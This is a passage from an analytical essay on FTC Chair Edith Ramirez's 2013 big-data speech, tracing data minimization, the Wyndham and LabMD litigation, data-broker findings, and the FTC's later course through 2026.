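The example is a stronger objection to her complaint that people rarely get a say in secondary uses. If the researchers had needed every patient's permission, many patients would not have replied, and those who did might have differed in health from those who didn't. The study would have been slower and possibly misleading. A strict deletion rule could also have harmed the study if Kaiser had erased the records of patients who left.

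Ramirez was too quick to say that "old data is of little value". She joked about her searches from law school, when she was struggling with the rule against perpetuities, and asked whether anyone should keep them in perpetuity. Probably no one should, but Lenard and Rubin described how Matthew Maury, a nineteenth-century naval officer, used the logbooks of past voyages to find faster shipping routes. PCAST also noted that historians and researchers who follow people over many years need old records. Nobody could have picked out all the useful records in advance, which is the best argument for letting companies keep more data than they need today.

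Old data can also be valuable to thieves. When hackers broke into T-Mobile in 2021, they took records, including Social Security numbers, of about 40 million former or prospective customers who had applied for credit. The number of current customers affected first appeared to be several times smaller. T-Mobile had little need for much of this information, but a Social Security number is just as useful to an identity thief years later.

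### The glass, the dam and the fraud figures

Ramirez illustrated her warning about breaches by comparing a small data set to a glass of water, which is easy to wipe up if it spills, and a large one to a dam, which causes a disaster if it bursts.

Lenard and Rubin looked for evidence that big data had made fraud and breaches worse and found none. Javelin Strategy and Research, a consultancy, estimated that annual losses from identity fraud averaged $29.1 billion in 2005–2009 and $19.2 billion in 2010–2013, a fall of about a third while the amount of data grew enormously. The number of breaches had risen slightly since 2005, but not in proportion to online sales. The number of stolen records had stayed level or declined a little, apart from jumps in 2007 and 2009 caused by three huge breaches.

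The fraud figures are a weak test of the dam comparison. Lenard and Rubin themselves attribute only about 15% of identity fraud to data breaches and other online causes. The rest came from causes such as stolen wallets and burglaries, so total fraud could fall even if breaches were becoming more dangerous. Their count of stolen records also had large gaps, because in some years only 30% of breach reports included a number. Three breaches account for the largest jumps in that count, which seems close to what the dam comparison would predict.

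The Identity Theft Resource Center, whose counts Lenard and Rubin had used, recorded about 600 breaches in 2013 and more than 3,100 "data compromises", a somewhat broader category, in 2024. American online sales grew roughly four and a half times over the same period, so the risk rose only a little by their preferred measure, breaches per dollar of online sales. That measure suits retailers better than customers, who care how often thieves get their data, however much people spend online.

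Javelin estimated losses from traditional identity fraud at about $27 billion in 2024, well above the 2010–2013 average. But as a share of the economy, they were less than half the 2005–2009 level, if the figures are comparable, even though breaches had become much more common. Banks have probably become better at spotting suspicious payments, which they do by analyzing large amounts of data, as Lenard and Rubin expected. These totals exclude the harm to people whose medical history or private messages become public.

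Ramirez's rule would also not have reduced the amount of data held in every case. In 2017 hackers stole information on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. A credit bureau needs Social Security numbers and dates of birth to tell borrowers apart, so most of that data had an identified purpose. Better security would have helped more than collecting less.

### Taking the names off

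Ramirez suggested that companies de-identify data to keep some of its value with less risk. Researchers, for example, could study a drug's side effects without knowing the patients' names. The FTC's 2012 Privacy Report set three conditions for de-identification. A company had to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone from identifying the people in the data, promise publicly not to re-identify them, and require anyone who received the data to keep it de-identified.

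PCAST called policy based on anonymization "futile", because each additional data set makes it easier to work out who someone is. Someone who knows the dates of a neighbor's two hospital stays, for example, might be able to find her record without a name. Ramirez conceded that the technique "isn't foolproof", and the FTC's conditions took some account of this. The second and third conditions are promises about how people will behave, and the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception. But relying on promises makes de-identification partly a rule on use, so it has the problem she described in her smartphone example. If someone re-identifies the patients, it may be hard to find out who did it.

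### The FTC adopts the term

Many people would now call Ramirez's First Commandment "data minimization," and Lenard and Rubin listed that among the solutions she had endorsed. She never used the phrase in her prepared text. FTC staff used it in *Privacy & Security in a Connected World* (January 2015), their report on the workshop about internet-connected devices that she had announced at Aspen. They defined it as the idea that companies should limit the data they collect and keep, and dispose of it when they no longer need it.

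The staff repeated two of Ramirez's reasons for limiting collection. Large stores of data attract thieves, and companies that hold a lot of data may use it in ways their customers don't expect. The staff rejected a system based only on use rules, partly because nobody had agreed on who would decide which uses were harmful. But their version was less strict than hers. A company could collect nothing, collect only what its product needed, collect less sensitive data, or de-identify what it had. If none of these suited its business goals, it could ask customers for consent to collect more.

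Some of her colleagues objected even to this. The commissioners voted 4–1 to issue the report, according to *Internet of Things Report*, an article in a policy journal. Wright (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, objected that the staff had not shown that their recommendations would make consumers better off. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen supported publication but criticized the endorsement of data minimization, according to ITIF (2015), a technology think tank that shared her concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that both commissioners warned against acting on speculative harms and asked for a more rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

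Wright was correct that the staff had offered reasons but no estimates. A full estimate would have had to weigh the breaches and abuses that deleting data prevents against the discoveries it prevents, and it is hard to see how the staff could have measured either. Skeptics of minimization could not put a number on the lost discoveries either.

### Minimization without notice and choice

The option to ask for consent was the weakest part of the 2015 version. Few people consider such requests carefully, so a company that does not want to minimize its data can usually get permission not to. Landau (2015), in *Science*, cited an estimate that an average person would need 244 hours to read the privacy policies of all the websites she visited in a year. More frequent requests would not help much, since people stop paying attention and click "Yes".

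Some later FTC officials wanted to keep the limits on collection in Ramirez's approach but drop its reliance on notice and consent. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued in 2021 for moving from notice and consent to data minimization. Samuel Levine, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, also rejected notice and choice in 2024 while supporting limits on collection. In their view, a company should not collect unnecessary data even if the customer consents.

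Maryland has gone furthest in writing this limit into law. Its Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and applies to companies' handling of data from April 2026. A company covered by the act may collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a product or service the customer asked for. It may collect sensitive data, such as health information, only if strictly necessary for that purpose, and may not sell it.

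Maryland's act fills a gap in the First Commandment, which does not say who identifies the purpose. Under Virginia's privacy law, for example, a company must limit collection to what it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so it can collect more by disclosing broader purposes, such as "research and product development". In Maryland, a company may collect only what it needs to provide what the customer requested. A flashlight app there would have trouble explaining why it needs a user's location.

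Congress has considered similar limits. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have restricted collection to what was necessary for a list of permitted purposes, and it passed a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022. A successor bill in 2024 also contained a data minimization rule. Neither bill reached a House floor vote.

The raw-material argument has since come up again in AI training, where developers want very large amounts of data and often cannot say which records will matter. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from Alexa indefinitely, and Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. Bedoya, by then an FTC commissioner, wrote that a company's wish to improve its algorithms did not override a legal ban on keeping data forever. That ban came from children's privacy rules, and no equally clear federal rule covers adults.

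Maryland's wording leaves room for dispute about adults' data. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the developer could say that training on the conversation helps to maintain the service, and the user could reply that she asked only for a recipe. Data minimization is already a legal principle in Europe, but a court in Cologne refused in May 2025 to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. The court accepted, in preliminary proceedings, that Meta had no equally effective and less intrusive way to reach its goal.

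## How was the speech received, and what came of its promises and requests?

Reporters who covered the speech in August 2013 wrote more about lawsuits than about limits on collection. In The Verge's *New FTC chief warns Google, Twitter, big data companies*, Carl Franzen wrote that the FTC would not be afraid to sue. The headline singled out Google and Twitter, which Ramirez had mentioned only as companies the agency had already taken action against. *FTC Warns Big Data Companies on Consumer Privacy* (Ramonas, 2013), in a legal newsletter, called the speech a "stern warning". The trade press also covered her requests to Congress. Brino's *FTC chief pledges tight rein on data* opened with her request for power to fine companies with weak data security.

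The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed Ramirez's call for companies to bring their practices "into the sunlight". In *FTC Chairwoman Calls for Transparency in Big Data*, EPIC recalled that it had asked Congress to regulate data brokers. It also wanted the FTC to enforce a general set of fair information practices against companies, whereas Ramirez was still asking Congress to write such practices into law.

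Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. ZwillGen told clients that the FTC "continues to be focused on big data". Ropes & Gray thought Ramirez had signaled more enforcement and advised companies to review their policies. The speech supports both readings, since she promised to "continue to be active" on data security but said that FCRA enforcement was "stepping up". Ramirez had also complained that people rarely get a say in secondary uses of their data, but Inside Privacy noted that she had not explained how companies should give them one.

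### Friel's case against law by settlement

Friel, a lawyer in private practice, made the fullest attack on the speech. In *Why We Don't Need the FTC on Big Data Lifeguard Duty*, he argued that Ramirez was turning recommendations into obligations. He had some grounds for this. Ramirez described her First Commandment in terms of "best practices", but she had begun by promising to explain how the FTC would make companies "live up to that obligation".

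Friel expected Ramirez to do it through the FTC's unfairness authority, and he doubted she could meet the legal test. He thought she was treating unnecessary data collection as an injury in itself. He accepted that the test would be easier to meet when hackers stole credit card numbers from a company whose security was far below industry custom. He thought online advertising based on people's browsing was a much harder case.

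Friel also objected to the way the FTC develops its standards. Later courts can rely on a judge's ruling in a disputed case because both sides have argued it. But a company that settles with the FTC may accept terms stricter than the law requires just to end the investigation. If the FTC then expects other companies to follow those terms, it in effect makes law without Congress and avoids its own rulemaking procedure, which requires substantial evidence that a practice is prevalent and gives the public a chance to comment. Friel pointed to the juice company POM Wonderful, which had persuaded an administrative judge to reject a stricter standard for health claims that the FTC had tried to establish through settlements.

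Friel was predicting what Ramirez would do. The only unfairness case she described in any detail was against the Wyndham hotel chain, where identity thieves had obtained more than half a million credit card files through three data breaches. This resembles the kind of case Friel found easier. But Wyndham was fighting the suit on much the same grounds as Friel's, and a second company soon made a similar challenge.

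### LabMD takes up the argument

On August 29, ten days after the speech, the FTC announced a complaint against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. The agency alleged that poor security had exposed a file with sensitive information about some 9,300 people on a public file-sharing network. Ropes & Gray's *FTC Complaint Against Medical Laboratory Signals Agency's Continued Intent to Assert Authority* (2013) noted that almost every company facing such allegations had settled, so no court had ruled on the merits of the FTC's theory.

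LabMD's lawyers included Cause of Action, a group that challenges what it sees as government overreach. They put the Aspen speech in Exhibit 30 to LabMD's *Petitioner's Motion for Stay Pending Review* (2013), according to the index in Cause of Action's *Related Documents*. LabMD filed the motion in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit on December 23. The court dismissed LabMD's petition two months later because the company had to take its claims to a district court first.

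The exhibit also contained other speeches by FTC commissioners, including one from April 2013, reproduced in FTC (2013), in which Maureen Ohlhausen advised businesses to collect only the information their operations require and to dispose of data they no longer need. She called much of her advice "just common sense". Less than two years later she criticized FTC staff for endorsing data minimization, so the First Commandment became more controversial as a privacy principle than it had been as security advice.

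LabMD made Friel's argument at greater length in March 2014, in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The company said that the FTC had never issued data security rules and was instead enforcing a "common law" of other companies' settlements and internet posts. It said the FTC had admitted that neither its complaint nor its proposed order prescribed specific security practices. It also objected that the commissioners approve a complaint and then judge the case. By then LabMD had stopped receiving new samples, and it blamed the FTC.

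The FTC had already given its answer in January, when it refused to dismiss the case in an order written by Commissioner Joshua Wright. According to Alston & Bird's *FTC Denies LabMD's Motion to Dismiss*, the FTC reasoned that Congress had defined unfairness in general terms because it wanted the agency to work out "on a case-by-case basis" which practices were unfair. The FTC therefore did not need a statute that mentioned data security, just as a court does not need a separate statute for every kind of negligence. This is a good reply to the claim that the FTC had no authority, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know, before it is sued, how much security is enough.

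### What the courts decided

In August 2015 the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against Wyndham, holding that the FTC could use its unfairness authority against poor data security even though Congress had passed narrower data security laws for particular industries. Wyndham had also argued that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" what the FTC required. The court replied that this standard applies when judges defer to an agency's interpretation of a law. Here the judges would interpret the statute themselves, so it was enough that Wyndham could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair. Hackers had broken into the company three times, which made it hard to argue that it had no warning.

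The court did accept part of Friel's point, agreeing that the FTC's settlements were of little use to a company working out what the law required, although the complaints in those cases could help. It did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, and the company settled in December 2015 without paying a fine.

An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case against LabMD in November 2015, finding that the agency had shown only that harm was possible, not that it was likely. The commissioners overruled him in July 2016. Ramirez wrote their opinion, which held that exposing someone's medical information without permission is a substantial injury even if nobody misuses it. That November the Eleventh Circuit put the FTC's order on hold and, as WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD* reported, questioned whether such intangible harm was enough.

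In June 2018 the same court threw out the order, but for a different reason. The FTC had told LabMD to set up a "reasonable" security program without telling it to stop doing anything in particular. The judges said no court could fairly enforce such an order, because LabMD could be held in contempt without having known what it had to do. They assumed for the sake of argument that the company's conduct had been unfair, so they did not resolve the dispute about intangible harm. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders.

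So Friel was wrong that the FTC needed a new law or rule before it could bring unfairness cases over data security, but he was right to worry about vague standards. Neither ruling establishes whether a company may collect data it does not need. The FTC came closer to that question in February 2017, the month Ramirez left, when it accused the television maker Vizio of unfairly tracking people's viewing without their consent. Vizio settled for $2.2 million, so no judge decided whether the tracking caused substantial injury. Ohlhausen, by then acting chair, supported the settlement but doubted that the injury was clear. In 2024 a federal judge in Idaho let the FTC proceed with an unfairness case against Kochava, which sold data on people's locations.

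### Promises and requests

Ramirez mostly kept the promises that depended on the FTC. Her requests to Congress went badly, though courts and states later provided parts of what she wanted.

| What Ramirez promised or requested | What happened |
|---|---|
| A report on nine data brokers by the end of 2013 | The FTC published it in May 2014 |
| A November workshop on connected devices | The FTC held it on November 19, 2013, and its staff reported in January 2015 |
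| More FCRA enforcement | Cases continued, including settlements with TeleCheck ($3.5 million, 2014) and TransUnion ($15 million, 2023, jointly with another agency) |
| A right to see and dispute or suppress data held by brokers | Congress did not create a general right; California opened a deletion system in 2026 |
| A baseline privacy law | Bills stalled in the House in 2022 and 2024 |
| Civil penalties for poor data security | Congress did not grant a general power |
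| Repeal of the common-carrier exception | Congress left it in place, but a court narrowed it in 2018 |
| A workable Do Not Track option | The voluntary standard failed; some states now require companies to honor a similar signal |

The FCRA promise was the easiest to keep because the cases were already under way. In a footnote, Ramirez listed a $3.5 million settlement with the check authorization company Certegy that the government had filed four days before she spoke. The FTC can seek fines for a first offense under the FCRA but usually not under Section 5, so she wanted Congress to allow such fines for data security violations. A company that breaks Section 5 generally risks a fine only if it then violates the resulting order, as Facebook did before paying $5 billion in 2019.

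In AdExchanger's 2016 article *Exiting FTC Commissioner Julie Brill*, Brill said the agency still lacked a general power to impose penalties, though she stressed its ability to win money back for consumers. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the main legal route the FTC had used to recover that money. This left the agency with less financial leverage over many companies than it had when Ramirez asked for more in 2013.

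The common-carrier exception stops the FTC from suing phone companies over their services as carriers. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the exception doesn't cover the companies' other activities, and let the FTC sue AT&T for slowing down customers' "unlimited" mobile data. Another appeals court ruled in January 2025 that internet access is not a common-carrier service, which left more of the mobile industry within the FTC's reach. The two rulings solved much of the problem Ramirez had described, but a later court or Congress could bring the problem back.

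Do Not Track let a browser ask websites not to track its user, but websites could ignore the request. The group trying to agree on a standard closed in January 2019. A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, has worked better because California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat it as a valid request not to sell the user's data. The state fined nobody for ignoring Do Not Track, but the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 in a case that included its failure to honor the newer signal. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer such a signal.

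### What the data brokers had

The FTC's report, *Data Brokers: A Call for Transparency and Accountability*, contains the evidence Ramirez had lacked at Aspen. The FTC found that one of the nine companies held 3,000 pieces of information on nearly every American consumer, and that another added three billion records to its database each month. The brokers got much of their data from one another, so a person who found a mistake would have had trouble tracing it to its source. Some brokers kept data indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with her First Commandment.

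The FTC also found that brokers used inferences to sort people into groups. Some categories, such as "Urban Scramble", consisted largely of low-income Latino and African American consumers. Others, such as "Diabetes Interest", suggested a medical condition. A company might use that label to advertise sugar-free food, but an insurer could use it to classify someone as a higher risk. Ramirez had called this danger data determinism. The FTC described how companies could use the labels but did not measure how often they used them that way.

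The FTC asked Congress to require a central website where people could find the brokers, see their own data and opt out. It also wanted brokers to disclose that they drew inferences from the data they collected. In 2024, Congress passed a narrower law against brokers selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. California's system comes closer to the FTC's proposal. Residents can send a single deletion request to every registered broker, and the law required brokers to start processing those requests in August 2026. But the system is built for deletion, so it does little to help people learn what brokers have inferred about them.

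In a speech to the Media Institute earlier in May 2014, before the report came out, Ramirez again asked for civil penalties and more openness from data brokers, according to The Regulatory Review. She still thought society could have the benefits of big data while reducing its risks. At Aspen she had worried about anyone an algorithm misjudged, but now she warned specifically of "discrimination by algorithm" against poorer people, who might get worse customer service or see different prices. She also announced a settlement with Snapchat in a deception case, the kind Friel thought the FTC should bring. Snapchat had promised that messages would "disappear forever" although recipients could easily keep them.

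### The FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In 2013 Ramirez led the FTC, whose commissioners the president could remove only for cause. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing such a cause. Slaughter held the seat Ramirez had once held, and Bedoya had quoted the Aspen speech in 2014. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's removal by six votes to three. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president must control the FTC because it "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

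The ruling did not change Section 5 or the FCRA, so the FTC can still bring the cases Ramirez described. But a president can now remove a commissioner for bringing them or for declining to. The agency may also face less internal criticism. When Ramirez was chair, Wright and Ohlhausen, both Republicans, published their objections to her staff's views on privacy. Slaughter's seat was still vacant in late 2026.

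Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chair in January 2025, has prioritized protecting children online. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they limit the risks companion chatbots pose to children, using the same power Ramirez had used on data brokers.

Ferguson has taken a narrower view than Ramirez on adults' data. In December 2024, when he was a commissioner but not yet chairman, the FTC brought cases against two location data brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. He agreed that it was unfair to sell records of people's precise movements without their real consent. But he dissented from the charges that it was unfair to sort people into sensitive categories or to keep their data indefinitely. Ramirez had warned against both practices at Aspen.
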